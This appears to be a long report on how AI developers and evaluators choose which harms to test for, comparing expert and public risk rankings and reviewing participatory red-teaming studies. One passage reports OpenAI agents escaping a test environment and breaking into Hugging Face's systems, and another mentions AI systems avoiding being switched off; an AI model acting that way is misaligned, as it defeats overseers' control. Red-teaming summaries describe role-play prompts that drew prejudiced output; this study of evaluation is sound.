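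Campaigners had asked for more. ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021) proposed that every regulatory decision about an AI system start with a human rights impact assessment that drew on input from affected communities and civil society. A regulator or independent expert would oversee the assessment, because developers have an incentive to classify their own systems as low-risk.

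The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) has stronger language for very large online platforms. Under recital 90, platforms should test their assumptions about risk with the groups most affected and, where appropriate, involve those groups' representatives in assessing risks and designing countermeasures. This fits the Grok case, where X could have asked people with experience of deepfake abuse about the image feature before offering it. But a recital only helps courts and regulators interpret a law, and does not create a duty by itself. Recital 90 also concerns the platform's own risk assessment, which need not change how a developer tests the underlying model.

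Two voluntary methods connect consultation more closely to measurement. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US standards agency NIST recommends consulting affected communities, domain experts and users to support assessments of a system, as necessary given the organisation's tolerance for risk. The recommendation is in the framework's guidance on selecting and applying measurements, so it can affect which tests an organisation runs. HUDERIA (2024), the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, includes stakeholder engagement as one of its four elements. Assessors using it judge a harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three criteria closely follow an older UN rule for deciding which harms a business should deal with first.

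### The UN rule: the most severe harms first

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011. They apply to businesses of every size and sector, including AI developers, and link consultation to setting priorities. Under the principles, a company should work out whom a new activity or major decision, such as a product launch, might harm and how before going ahead. It should use human rights expertise and consult potentially affected groups directly, allowing for language and other barriers. If direct consultation is impossible, it should consider reasonable alternatives, such as consulting independent experts and civil society. It should then make someone responsible for acting on the findings, provide a budget, and check the results using feedback from the people affected.

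Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The company judges severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". The Principles do not define these three terms, but the UN human rights office explained them in a 2012 interpretive guide. The table applies them to Grok's sexual deepfakes.

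| Test | What it asks | Grok's sexual deepfakes | Who can best supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave is the harm to each person? | Often grave: a loss of privacy and dignity, with lasting distress for some victims | Victims, and clinicians who have treated many of them |
| Scope | How many people does it affect, or could it affect? | Probably very many: an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days, though some women appear in several | Researchers who sample the images |
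| Irremediable character | How far could anyone restore the victims to their earlier position? | Only partly: X could restrict the feature but could not recall every copy | Victims, lawyers and the platform's engineers |

Deepfakes rank high on all three tests, though they do not clearly meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. Unlike those criteria, the UN rule sets no minimum level of harm. Severity is relative to the other harms a company has identified, so even a company whose products could never kill anyone has a most severe harm to prioritize. Victims can help most in assessing scale and irremediability, because an outsider could easily underestimate what happened to them. The company still decides how to rank the harms, but victims supply evidence for that decision.

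Principle 24 does not always favour people who are being harmed today. An engineered epidemic would be worse than deepfakes on all three tests, since it would kill people, might kill millions, and nobody could undo the deaths. Likelihood is not one of the tests, so a developer that applied the rule literally would put a remote catastrophe ahead of a harm that happens every day, much as developers' own frameworks for severe risks already do. However, the principle only sets the order in which a company addresses its harms, and the company should still address them all.

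The three tests can also rank harms differently. A mistranslated medicine label might kill one patient, while a slow loss of skills could slightly harm hundreds of millions of people. The label is worse on scale and irremediability, but the loss of skills is worse on scope. The United Nations gives no formula for combining the tests, so two companies could follow the rule in good faith and test for different harms.

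### The human-rights case

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that people decide which AI risks to name, measure and address, and that technical language hides those decisions. Much of the public debate treats risk as an objective property of a model. Managing it then falls to developers and technical evaluators, and questions about who is accountable, whose rights are at stake and who is owed a remedy get less attention. Domino and Weedon argue that even words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" direct attention to technical fixes and the company's own risks and away from the rights of individuals.

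One of Domino and Weedon's examples is the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". Domino and Weedon point out that an independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, even though it detailed several human design decisions that contributed to the breach. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May. Anyone who attributes the incident only to the model's capabilities will look for a better capability test, and may not ask who saw the warning and what they did about it.

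Their argument is strongest for choosing risk areas, because human rights, unlike a usage policy, are a list that the developer did not write. Under the UN Principles, a company should consider at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour conventions, which include privacy, health and work. It would then have to ask how its product affects those rights even if no user had complained. But evaluators would also need to decide how to word a prompt or score an image, which a right to privacy does not specify. In the Hugging Face case, a human rights lawyer could help establish who was accountable, but engineers would still have to build the test that detects the next escape.

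The people who write the standards also make choices. Orembo describes a dispute about this at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Delegates in the safety session mostly discussed how to make national frameworks compatible and said little about what safety means. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. If that is right, a developer could follow every international standard and still test mainly for harms that people in those places have noticed.

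### Compliance on paper

A company can consult people and then run the tests it had already planned. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code surveys 1,000 people about manipulation, files a summary and records that the survey informed its evaluations. The Code sets no minimum for how much the answers must change those evaluations. The developer has to explain to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, how it identified risks, but no provision specifically requires it to list the concerns it heard and rejected. It publishes a summary of its reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the people surveyed may never learn how the developer used their answers.

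This objection is strong against a bare duty to consult, but a record of the consultation still has some value. The Code requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and the AI Office can ask to see them. If most respondents had described investment scams and the developer had tested only for political persuasion, an official could ask about the discrepancy. Under the UN Principles, a company should also publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. However, no regulator enforces the Principles as such, and a company can describe almost any meeting as "meaningful consultation".

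Unchanged tests are also poor evidence that a consultation was empty. The evaluators may already have covered everything people raised, and then changing a test would only have made the consultation look successful. It would be better to require developers to publish each main concern with either the test that covers it or the reason for leaving it out. A developer could still refuse to test for something, but the people it consulted could see the refusal and dispute the reason. For biological weapons, some reasons might be too dangerous to publish. The developer could give those to the AI Office, which already receives unredacted copies of signatories' safety frameworks.

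## Do experts and the public rank AI harms differently?

Experts and the general public rank many AI harms in a similar order, but the public sees more risk overall and worries much more about losing jobs and human contact. Few researchers have asked both groups the same questions, so many claims about a gap compare answers to different questions. Where a gap exists, an evaluator needs to know why. Sharing information or running a new test may resolve it, but neither will help if the two groups care about different things.

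### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and panellists scored only those they said they knew about.

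For each risk, a panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The researchers described every level in ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
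| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Each risk's score is its average level, from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues call this score severity, but it also depends on likelihood. A risk with an even chance of a negligible or a catastrophic outcome scores 3, the same as a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm.

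Panellists answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks scored highest under business as usual:

| Risk | Score, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
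| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics: companies or states racing to deploy AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within this table means little, because only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last two replaced competitive dynamics and false information in the top five. The estimate for misalignment, in which an AI system acts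 against human goals, fell from about 17% to 9%. Panellists may have thought that the risks with the largest falls were easier to reduce, or the highest estimates may have had further to fall. The results don't show which explanation is right.

Evaluators can use only part of this ranking, because they can't measure a race between companies or the concentration of wealth by sending prompts to a model. Developers' frontier safety frameworks already cover weapons and many of the dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can test directly for false information, but it is not one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories or one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must always examine.

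The ranking also changed with the question. When every panellist could pick up to three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralisation second with 23.5%. Even the top concern got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. Overreliance on AI came 20th by score but eighth in this vote. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about something the scale doesn't measure.

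Panellists also rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave both groups minimal to moderate responsibility for most risks, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One panellist considered a person who doesn't get a loan because of a biased system more vulnerable than the bank that uses it. Some panellists may have suffered such harms themselves, but the researchers chose them for their expertise.

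### How far to trust the experts' figures

The percentages are what panellists believed. Nobody has checked them against how often such events occur, and most of the catastrophes have no precedent.

The levels of harm may not match across areas either. US government agencies typically value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be worth over $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion financial threshold for catastrophe. A panellist who thought mainly about money could therefore have a much lower bar for catastrophe than one who thought about deaths. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some harms already cost more than that every year, which left a $50 billion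 loss outside all of the levels.

In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If they would change little, AI may have added little to existing dangers. OpenAI's "net new" criterion addresses the same problem. The objection is strongest for fraud, inequality and cyberattacks, which existed before AI, and weakest for misalignment, which cannot happen without it.

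The panels ranged from 163 specialists for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. People who specialise in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Of the panellists who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. These limitations make the study weak evidence for an exact order or any single percentage, but it is still good evidence of which risks specialists take most seriously.

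Experts' record in forecasting AI is only modestly reassuring. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about future AI progress and long-term risks. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from two developers reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated progress, though the experts came closer. In its 2025 review, the institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw in AI.

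Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Nobody yet knows which group is right. Forecasting a harm also differs from forecasting a capability, because the harm depends on what criminals, regulators and ordinary users do with the system. An expert who correctly predicts that a model will be able to write convincing scam messages may still be far wrong about how many people will lose their savings.

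### What the public worries about

Polls show what worries people, but usually not how they would rank a full list of harms. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 US adults, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. Respondents judged five possible consequences of AI's growth:

| Possible consequence | Share of US adults calling it a "high risk" |
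|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the Delphi scores because the questions differ too much. The panel estimated the chance of specific outcomes by 2030, while the poll did not define "high risk" or give a date. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance could reasonably call that a high risk, since everyone would die. The pollsters also chose the five items, so the results don't show whether people would have ranked false information or deepfakes above any of them.

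Small changes in wording also affect poll results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In the ABC poll, about two weeks later, less than half that share called extinction a high risk. Both results can be true because people can be concerned about a danger they consider unlikely. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that many people take a middle answer when pollsters offer one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. All five still found more negative than positive views of AI. Polls therefore measure the general mood more reliably than how people rank particular harms.

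Other polls ask what government should do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone might want government to protect workers because they think companies won't, so their answer is weak evidence of how likely job losses are.

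People can name more risks than fit on a short list. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 960 people in the United States considered scenarios of AI failing in particular settings. Eight specialists in responsible AI had checked the scenarios beforehand. The participants identified a wide range of risks, although earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a narrow set. Evaluators can also ask the public to rank harms directly, as happened in a 2023 exercise with OpenAI.

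None of these polls specifically recruited people who were especially exposed to a harm, so the averages may not reflect what such people think. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver whom the AP interviewed about its poll, said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. In an earlier Pew survey, only 33% of US adults expected fewer jobs for truck drivers. Most of those adults have never driven a truck for a living, so an evaluator can learn little from that figure about drivers' own views.

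Still, exposure to a harm may affect how people rank it less than one would expect. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, but the share who did was similar across income groups. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues found that AI practitioners rated values such as fairness and safety as less important than a representative sample of Americans did. But the people most likely to prioritise fairness were those with liberal views, not those who reported having experienced discrimination. Evaluators who consult people exposed to a harm should therefore expect to learn what happened to them, but shouldn't assume they will all rank that harm first.

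### Same questions, different answers

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented work for AI conferences. The surveys ran between August and October 2024, before the incidents and much of the progress of the past two years. Similar shares of the public and experts were extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI (66% and 70%) and biased decisions (55% of each). More of the public than of the experts had this level of concern about job losses (56% against 25%) and less connection between people (57% against 37%).

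The groups also had different things at stake. McClain and colleagues asked both groups whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and 76% of experts expected to benefit, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since an AI researcher with valuable skills may benefit from the same technology that may take a cashier's job.

Experts' views also differ by gender. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Men made up 68% of the Delphi panel, so a more balanced panel might have given different scores. However, the Pew result concerns general optimism, not the ranking of harms.

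*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) provides the most detailed comparison. In the study, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true. The table gives average answers to three of these questions, on a scale from −100 to +100.

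| Within ten years, AI ... | Likely? Experts / public | Personal risk? Experts / public | Good or bad? Experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / +18 | +44 / +57 | −51 / −46 |
| makes society lazy | −4 / +27 | +10 / +38 | −27 / −36 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 / +46 | +46 / +49 | +3 / −34 |
| divides society | +44 / +42 | +58 / +47 | −78 / −40 |

Experts were more optimistic than the public on average, but they did not play down every harm. Both groups agreed that loss of control would be bad, but only the public thought it likely. Experts considered large job losses more likely than the public did, and both groups saw similar personal risk, but experts were nearly neutral about the outcome while the public disliked it. Experts viewed the prospect of AI dividing society much more negatively than the public did.

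Across all 71 statements, the two groups' answers followed a similar pattern. The correlation was 0.86 for ratings of how good or bad each statement was and 0.73 for ratings of how likely it was, where 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly. The groups differed more in how high their ratings were overall. The public's average rating of personal risk was +35, and the experts' was +19. Experts also gave risk less weight in their overall judgement of AI, with perceived benefits counting about three times as much as perceived risks, compared with about twice as much for the public.

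The figures for individual statements are rough because only about 25 experts rated each one. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through academic networks and emails to authors, and only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The study is better evidence that experts and the public disagree in several ways than of how large each disagreement is.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison that also suggests voters and experts differ in their level of concern. US voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more damaging than AI experts did, though both groups favoured regulation.

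### Why the rankings diverge

Psychologists were studying such gaps long before AI became a public concern. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reported that experts' ratings of a risk closely followed estimates of how many people it killed each year. Laypeople could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings depended more on other features. One group of features, which Slovic called dread, included a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. People also rated a risk higher if it was unknown, meaning new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

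On this account, a lay ranking can reflect aspects of harm that a count of deaths leaves out. The woman pictured in a sexual deepfake, for example, bears the harm, gets none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk. An evaluator who counts only injuries and money would miss both the unfairness and the lack of consent. Loss of control over AI has several features that make people dread a risk. These may help explain why it worries the public so much, but they can't explain why the public considers it more likely.

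Slovic's account also matters in practice because public concern can influence which risks get the most effort. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems by the risk each posed to health, nature and human welfare. They judged indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, to be a high risk and put hazardous waste sites much lower. In opinion polls, the public was far more worried about chemical waste than about radon. The agency found that its priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched its specialists' estimates.

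The comparison favours experts in the case of radon, which has no smell and causes cancer years later. Victims could hardly have drawn attention to it, and a ranking by public concern would have left many of them unprotected. But the specialists deliberately left out whether people chose a risk and how fairly it was distributed. A family living beside a waste site could accept every estimate in the report and still object that a company had imposed the danger on them. AI developers have the opposite imbalance from the agency's, since their frameworks follow expert threat models and none of the tracked risks described so far concerns human contact or jobs.

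In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), an influential reply to Slovic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that people have values that a death count ignores, but argues that many lay judgements are mistaken. People think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall an example, so their rankings follow recent news. Strong emotion can make them focus on the worst outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. They may also overlook the benefits of something they fear. Sunstein thinks governments should respect people's values but not act on their mistakes.

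Brauner and colleagues' results give Sunstein some support. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, and the correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). A general dislike of AI could lead people to rate its risks higher and its benefits lower, but some people may give those ratings because they expect AI to bring them high risk and little benefit.

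Recent news may also have affected the polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry in September, and hacking topped the ABC list a month later. Both polls followed the Hugging Face breach in July. But the Delphi panel had already put weapons and cyberattacks near the top in late 2025, so people who worried about hacking after the breach were not necessarily wrong. The breach was also evidence about what AI systems can do, so it made sense to consider it. Sunstein's objection applies more clearly to someone who stops worrying about an older harm just because it is no longer in the news.

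Differences in knowledge do not fully explain the gap between experts and the public. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. They also cite research in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more. Teaching the public about AI could therefore increase concern about some harms and reduce it about others.

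### Facts, values or information?

Evaluators can find out what kind of disagreement they face by changing one thing at a time:

1. Ask both groups the same question about a specific outcome, including who suffers it, how many people it affects and by when. If the gap disappears, they had been answering different questions.
2. Have the groups exchange evidence, including what affected people have seen for themselves, and ask again. If the gap closes, one side probably lacked information.
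3. Look at the predictions that still differ. These are open questions of fact, which evaluators can try to answer with a test or a study.
4. Tell both groups to assume the same facts about two harms and ask which to test for first. If they still disagree, they probably differ in values.

A disagreement can have several of these causes at once, so the team should complete every step even if an early one reduces the gap. At step two, a persuasive speaker may change people's minds without teaching them anything, so the evidence should come from more than one side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, recording how much risk people saw and how confident they were. People who choose to attend such a talk may react differently from the general public.

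Experts can lack information too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of 111 surveyed AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may have made them less concerned, or they may never have looked into a risk they already considered implausible.

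The gap between expert and public concern about skill loss may partly reflect differences in the questions. While 62% of Americans see a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, overreliance came 20th of 24 in the Delphi scores. However, the Delphi category also included emotional dependence and unsafe use in medical emergencies, and a separate category covered the loss of human agency. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that panellists may have found the thresholds for catastrophe easier to imagine for attacks than for gradual social change. This may help explain why overreliance ranked higher when panellists were asked to name their top concerns.

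The closest thing to a question about skill loss put to both groups is Brauner and colleagues' statement that AI "makes society lazy", although laziness is not the same as losing a skill. The public rated it 30 points likelier than the experts did. Both groups thought it would be bad, and their ratings of how bad differed by only eight points. This suggests they mainly disagree about what will happen. Their values may still differ, because nobody asked them to weigh skill loss against another harm.

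Experts and the public may differ partly because each lacks information the other has. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that about half of US adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, but their answers don't show what they had seen that led them to expect this. A teacher might describe pupils who can no longer start an essay alone, and a researcher might know whether pupils recover the skill after a month without AI. Until each has heard the other's evidence, nobody can tell how much their predictions would still differ.

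To check whether experts and the public differ in values, an evaluator could ask both groups to assume that a tenth of newly trained doctors will be unable to read a scan without AI, and that AI-assisted scams will cost 10,000 people their savings. Each group would then choose which harm to test for first. The evaluator could do this in an afternoon, before anyone knows whether either prediction is correct.

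Researchers would need several months to find out whether using AI for a task affects people's ability to do it without AI. They would have to follow people who use AI for the task and similar people who don't, then test both groups without it. Neither a vote nor another round of expert scores can replace that study. Public concern is still a good reason to begin early, because researchers may struggle to find a comparison group once nearly everyone uses AI for the task.

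## What do people with direct experience find that experts miss?

People with direct experience of a harm sometimes notice things that experts overlook, and the clearest cases come from farming and medicine. The evidence from AI is weaker. Members of a targeted group judge some chatbot answers more strictly than outsiders do, but researchers have rarely given likely victims and domain experts the same task and compared what each group found. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether experts would have missed the harms that victims discovered.

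### Sheep farmers and arthritis patients

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Its scientists expected the problem to pass within about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his paper *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) describes what went wrong.

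The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants stop absorbing it. In the acidic, peaty soils of the hills, grass continued to absorb caesium, and sheep ate the grass. The farmers had no special knowledge of this chemistry, but they knew how hill sheep live. When officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, the farmers replied that there was too little of it and that overgrazing would ruin later feed. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in a pen, and the scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason.

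Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials blamed Chernobyl. Later measurements traced only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers were partly right. A failed trial and a laboratory measurement thus tested the farmers' claims without relying on anyone's opinion. But Wynne didn't set out to count how often the farmers were wrong, so his study can't show how reliable they were overall. Much of what they contributed came from their work rather than from being victims of the contamination.

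In the second case, patients noticed what experts had missed because they had the illness. OMERACT, an international group that agrees on which outcomes rheumatology trials should measure, began in 1992 as a meeting of doctors and researchers. They settled on a core set for rheumatoid arthritis that included pain, swollen joints, physical function and blood markers of inflammation. Patients first took part in 2002, and they pointed out that the set left out fatigue, which many of them considered one of the worst effects of the disease.

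Researchers then interviewed more patients and examined whether questionnaires could measure fatigue reliably and detect changes in it. In 2006 the meeting recommended that trials measure fatigue alongside the core set, as Kirwan and colleagues reported in *Patient Perspective* (2007). Ten years of discussion among professionals at earlier meetings had left fatigue off the list, which provides a rough comparison. Rheumatologists already knew that their patients were tired. The patients changed how much importance they gave to measuring fatigue, though researchers still had to work out how to measure it.

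### Members and outsiders compared

The best comparison in AI comes from Google DeepMind. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying each time to make it break a particular safety rule. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the researchers told the attackers which group to target, by race, gender or both. They assigned attacks to both members of the targeted group and outsiders. Members normally rated the resulting conversations, but the researchers deliberately gave some to outsiders.

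| What the researchers compared | Members | Outsiders | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the chatbot as breaking the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Rated it as breaking the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | No |
| Rated it as breaking the rule, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | Yes |
| Succeeded in making it break the target rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Succeeded in making it break any rule | 41% | 35% | No |

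One passage in the paper gives the outsiders' combined rating as 30%, but the paper's tables show 38% or 39%, so the gap is probably about six points.

Members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or expressed a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when it failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. Only 17% of these conversations had ratings from both groups, so differences between the conversations could explain part of the gap. There was also no independent standard for who was right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members have more authority to judge offence against their own group. That is plausible for whether a remark demeans someone, but raters also disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" hatred, which depends on the wording of the rule.

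Members had no clear advantage as attackers. The researchers had expected them to know the common slurs and tropes better, and perhaps they did, but this did not help them break the target rule. This suggests that experience matters more for scoring an answer than for provoking it. The study could not test whether members would have chosen different harms, because the researchers chose the rule and the group in advance. The outsiders were ordinary participants from other groups, not specialists in hate speech. A sociologist of racism who belongs to none of the targeted groups might have noticed the indirect references too.

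A systematic design can find some blind spots without special knowledge. By combining race and gender in its instructions, the team found that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately could have missed this.

### Students from the wrong universities

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) let the targets of a stereotype look for harms more freely. They recruited 20 people who had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans regard as inferior. After some training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

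One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to imagine a parent who interviews a tutor and then mocks him on the phone to a friend. ChatGPT added its own insults, saying that the tutor looked shabby and would shrink in front of the child. An outside evaluator could have thought of a job interview, but probably wouldn't have thought of this phone call.

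The 63% success rate is hard to interpret by itself because the participants scored their own attempts. In 37 attempts, they told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot that complies has failed a safety test. Some other answers were harmful in a less obvious way, presenting discrimination as a fact of life and advising the person to overcome it by personal effort. A scoring rule based only on insults would pass those answers, but the participants consistently considered them harmful.

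Several participants believed an outsider could not have asked such searching questions. The study can't confirm this because no outsiders or domain experts took part, and the researchers call for a direct comparison. The Google DeepMind result gives some reason to doubt the participants' belief. Experience of prejudice also evidently doesn't make everyone sensitive to the same failures, since the Korean participants often blamed the chatbot for failing to refute a prejudiced remark, a complaint more typical of outsiders in the American study.

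### Stereotypes reported by the people they hurt

A survey can reach more people than a red-teaming session. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. The researchers drew 182 distinct claims from the answers and combined them with names and sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair make the same claim, one about an LGBTQ+ person and the other about someone straight or cisgender. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model gives the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person the higher probability, so 50 means no bias overall.

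The 20 models tested, all small and old by current standards, averaged 66.5. The average was 60.0 for sentences about people described as queer and 75.9 for those about asexual people. Some earlier tests could not have found this variation because they treated LGBTQ+ identity as a single category. But nobody asked specialists in anti-LGBTQ+ prejudice to write their own list. Comparing it with the 182 claims would have shown directly what each group missed.

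The researchers compared insiders' and outsiders' words once, though only as training material. They gave 16 models extra training on either news articles or tweets about LGBTQ+ issues. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. They conclude that direct input from the community is valuable. But tweets differ from news in many ways besides who wrote them, and the researchers found the tweets by searching for hashtags, so some of the writers may not have been LGBTQ+.

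Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, repeated the method with 203 Jewish respondents. They point out that StereoSet, a widely used test for bias, covered stereotypes about Christianity, Islam and Hinduism but none about Jews. Any survey of Jewish people would have exposed this gap, but so would asking a historian, and one of the three researchers works in Jewish studies.

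The gap in StereoSet shows that people who build tests can miss an obvious harm, but not that specialists in that harm would miss it. Test builders often work without such specialists. None of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported working with experts outside computer science specifically to red team language models. When victims improve a test, they may therefore be filling a gap that a domain expert could also have filled. A comparison between victims and those experts would help evaluators decide whom to invite, but it is missing.

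### A test that disabled people could veto

In *DisaBench* (2026), Microsoft researchers Kim, Tanase and Mallon gave disabled people an unusual amount of control over which harms to include. The researchers held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and developed a list of twelve kinds of harm with disabled contributors and red-teaming specialists. A harm stayed on the list only if testers could observe it in a model's answers and the contributors recognised it as meaningful, so the contributors could effectively veto a harm that was easy to measure but didn't matter to them.

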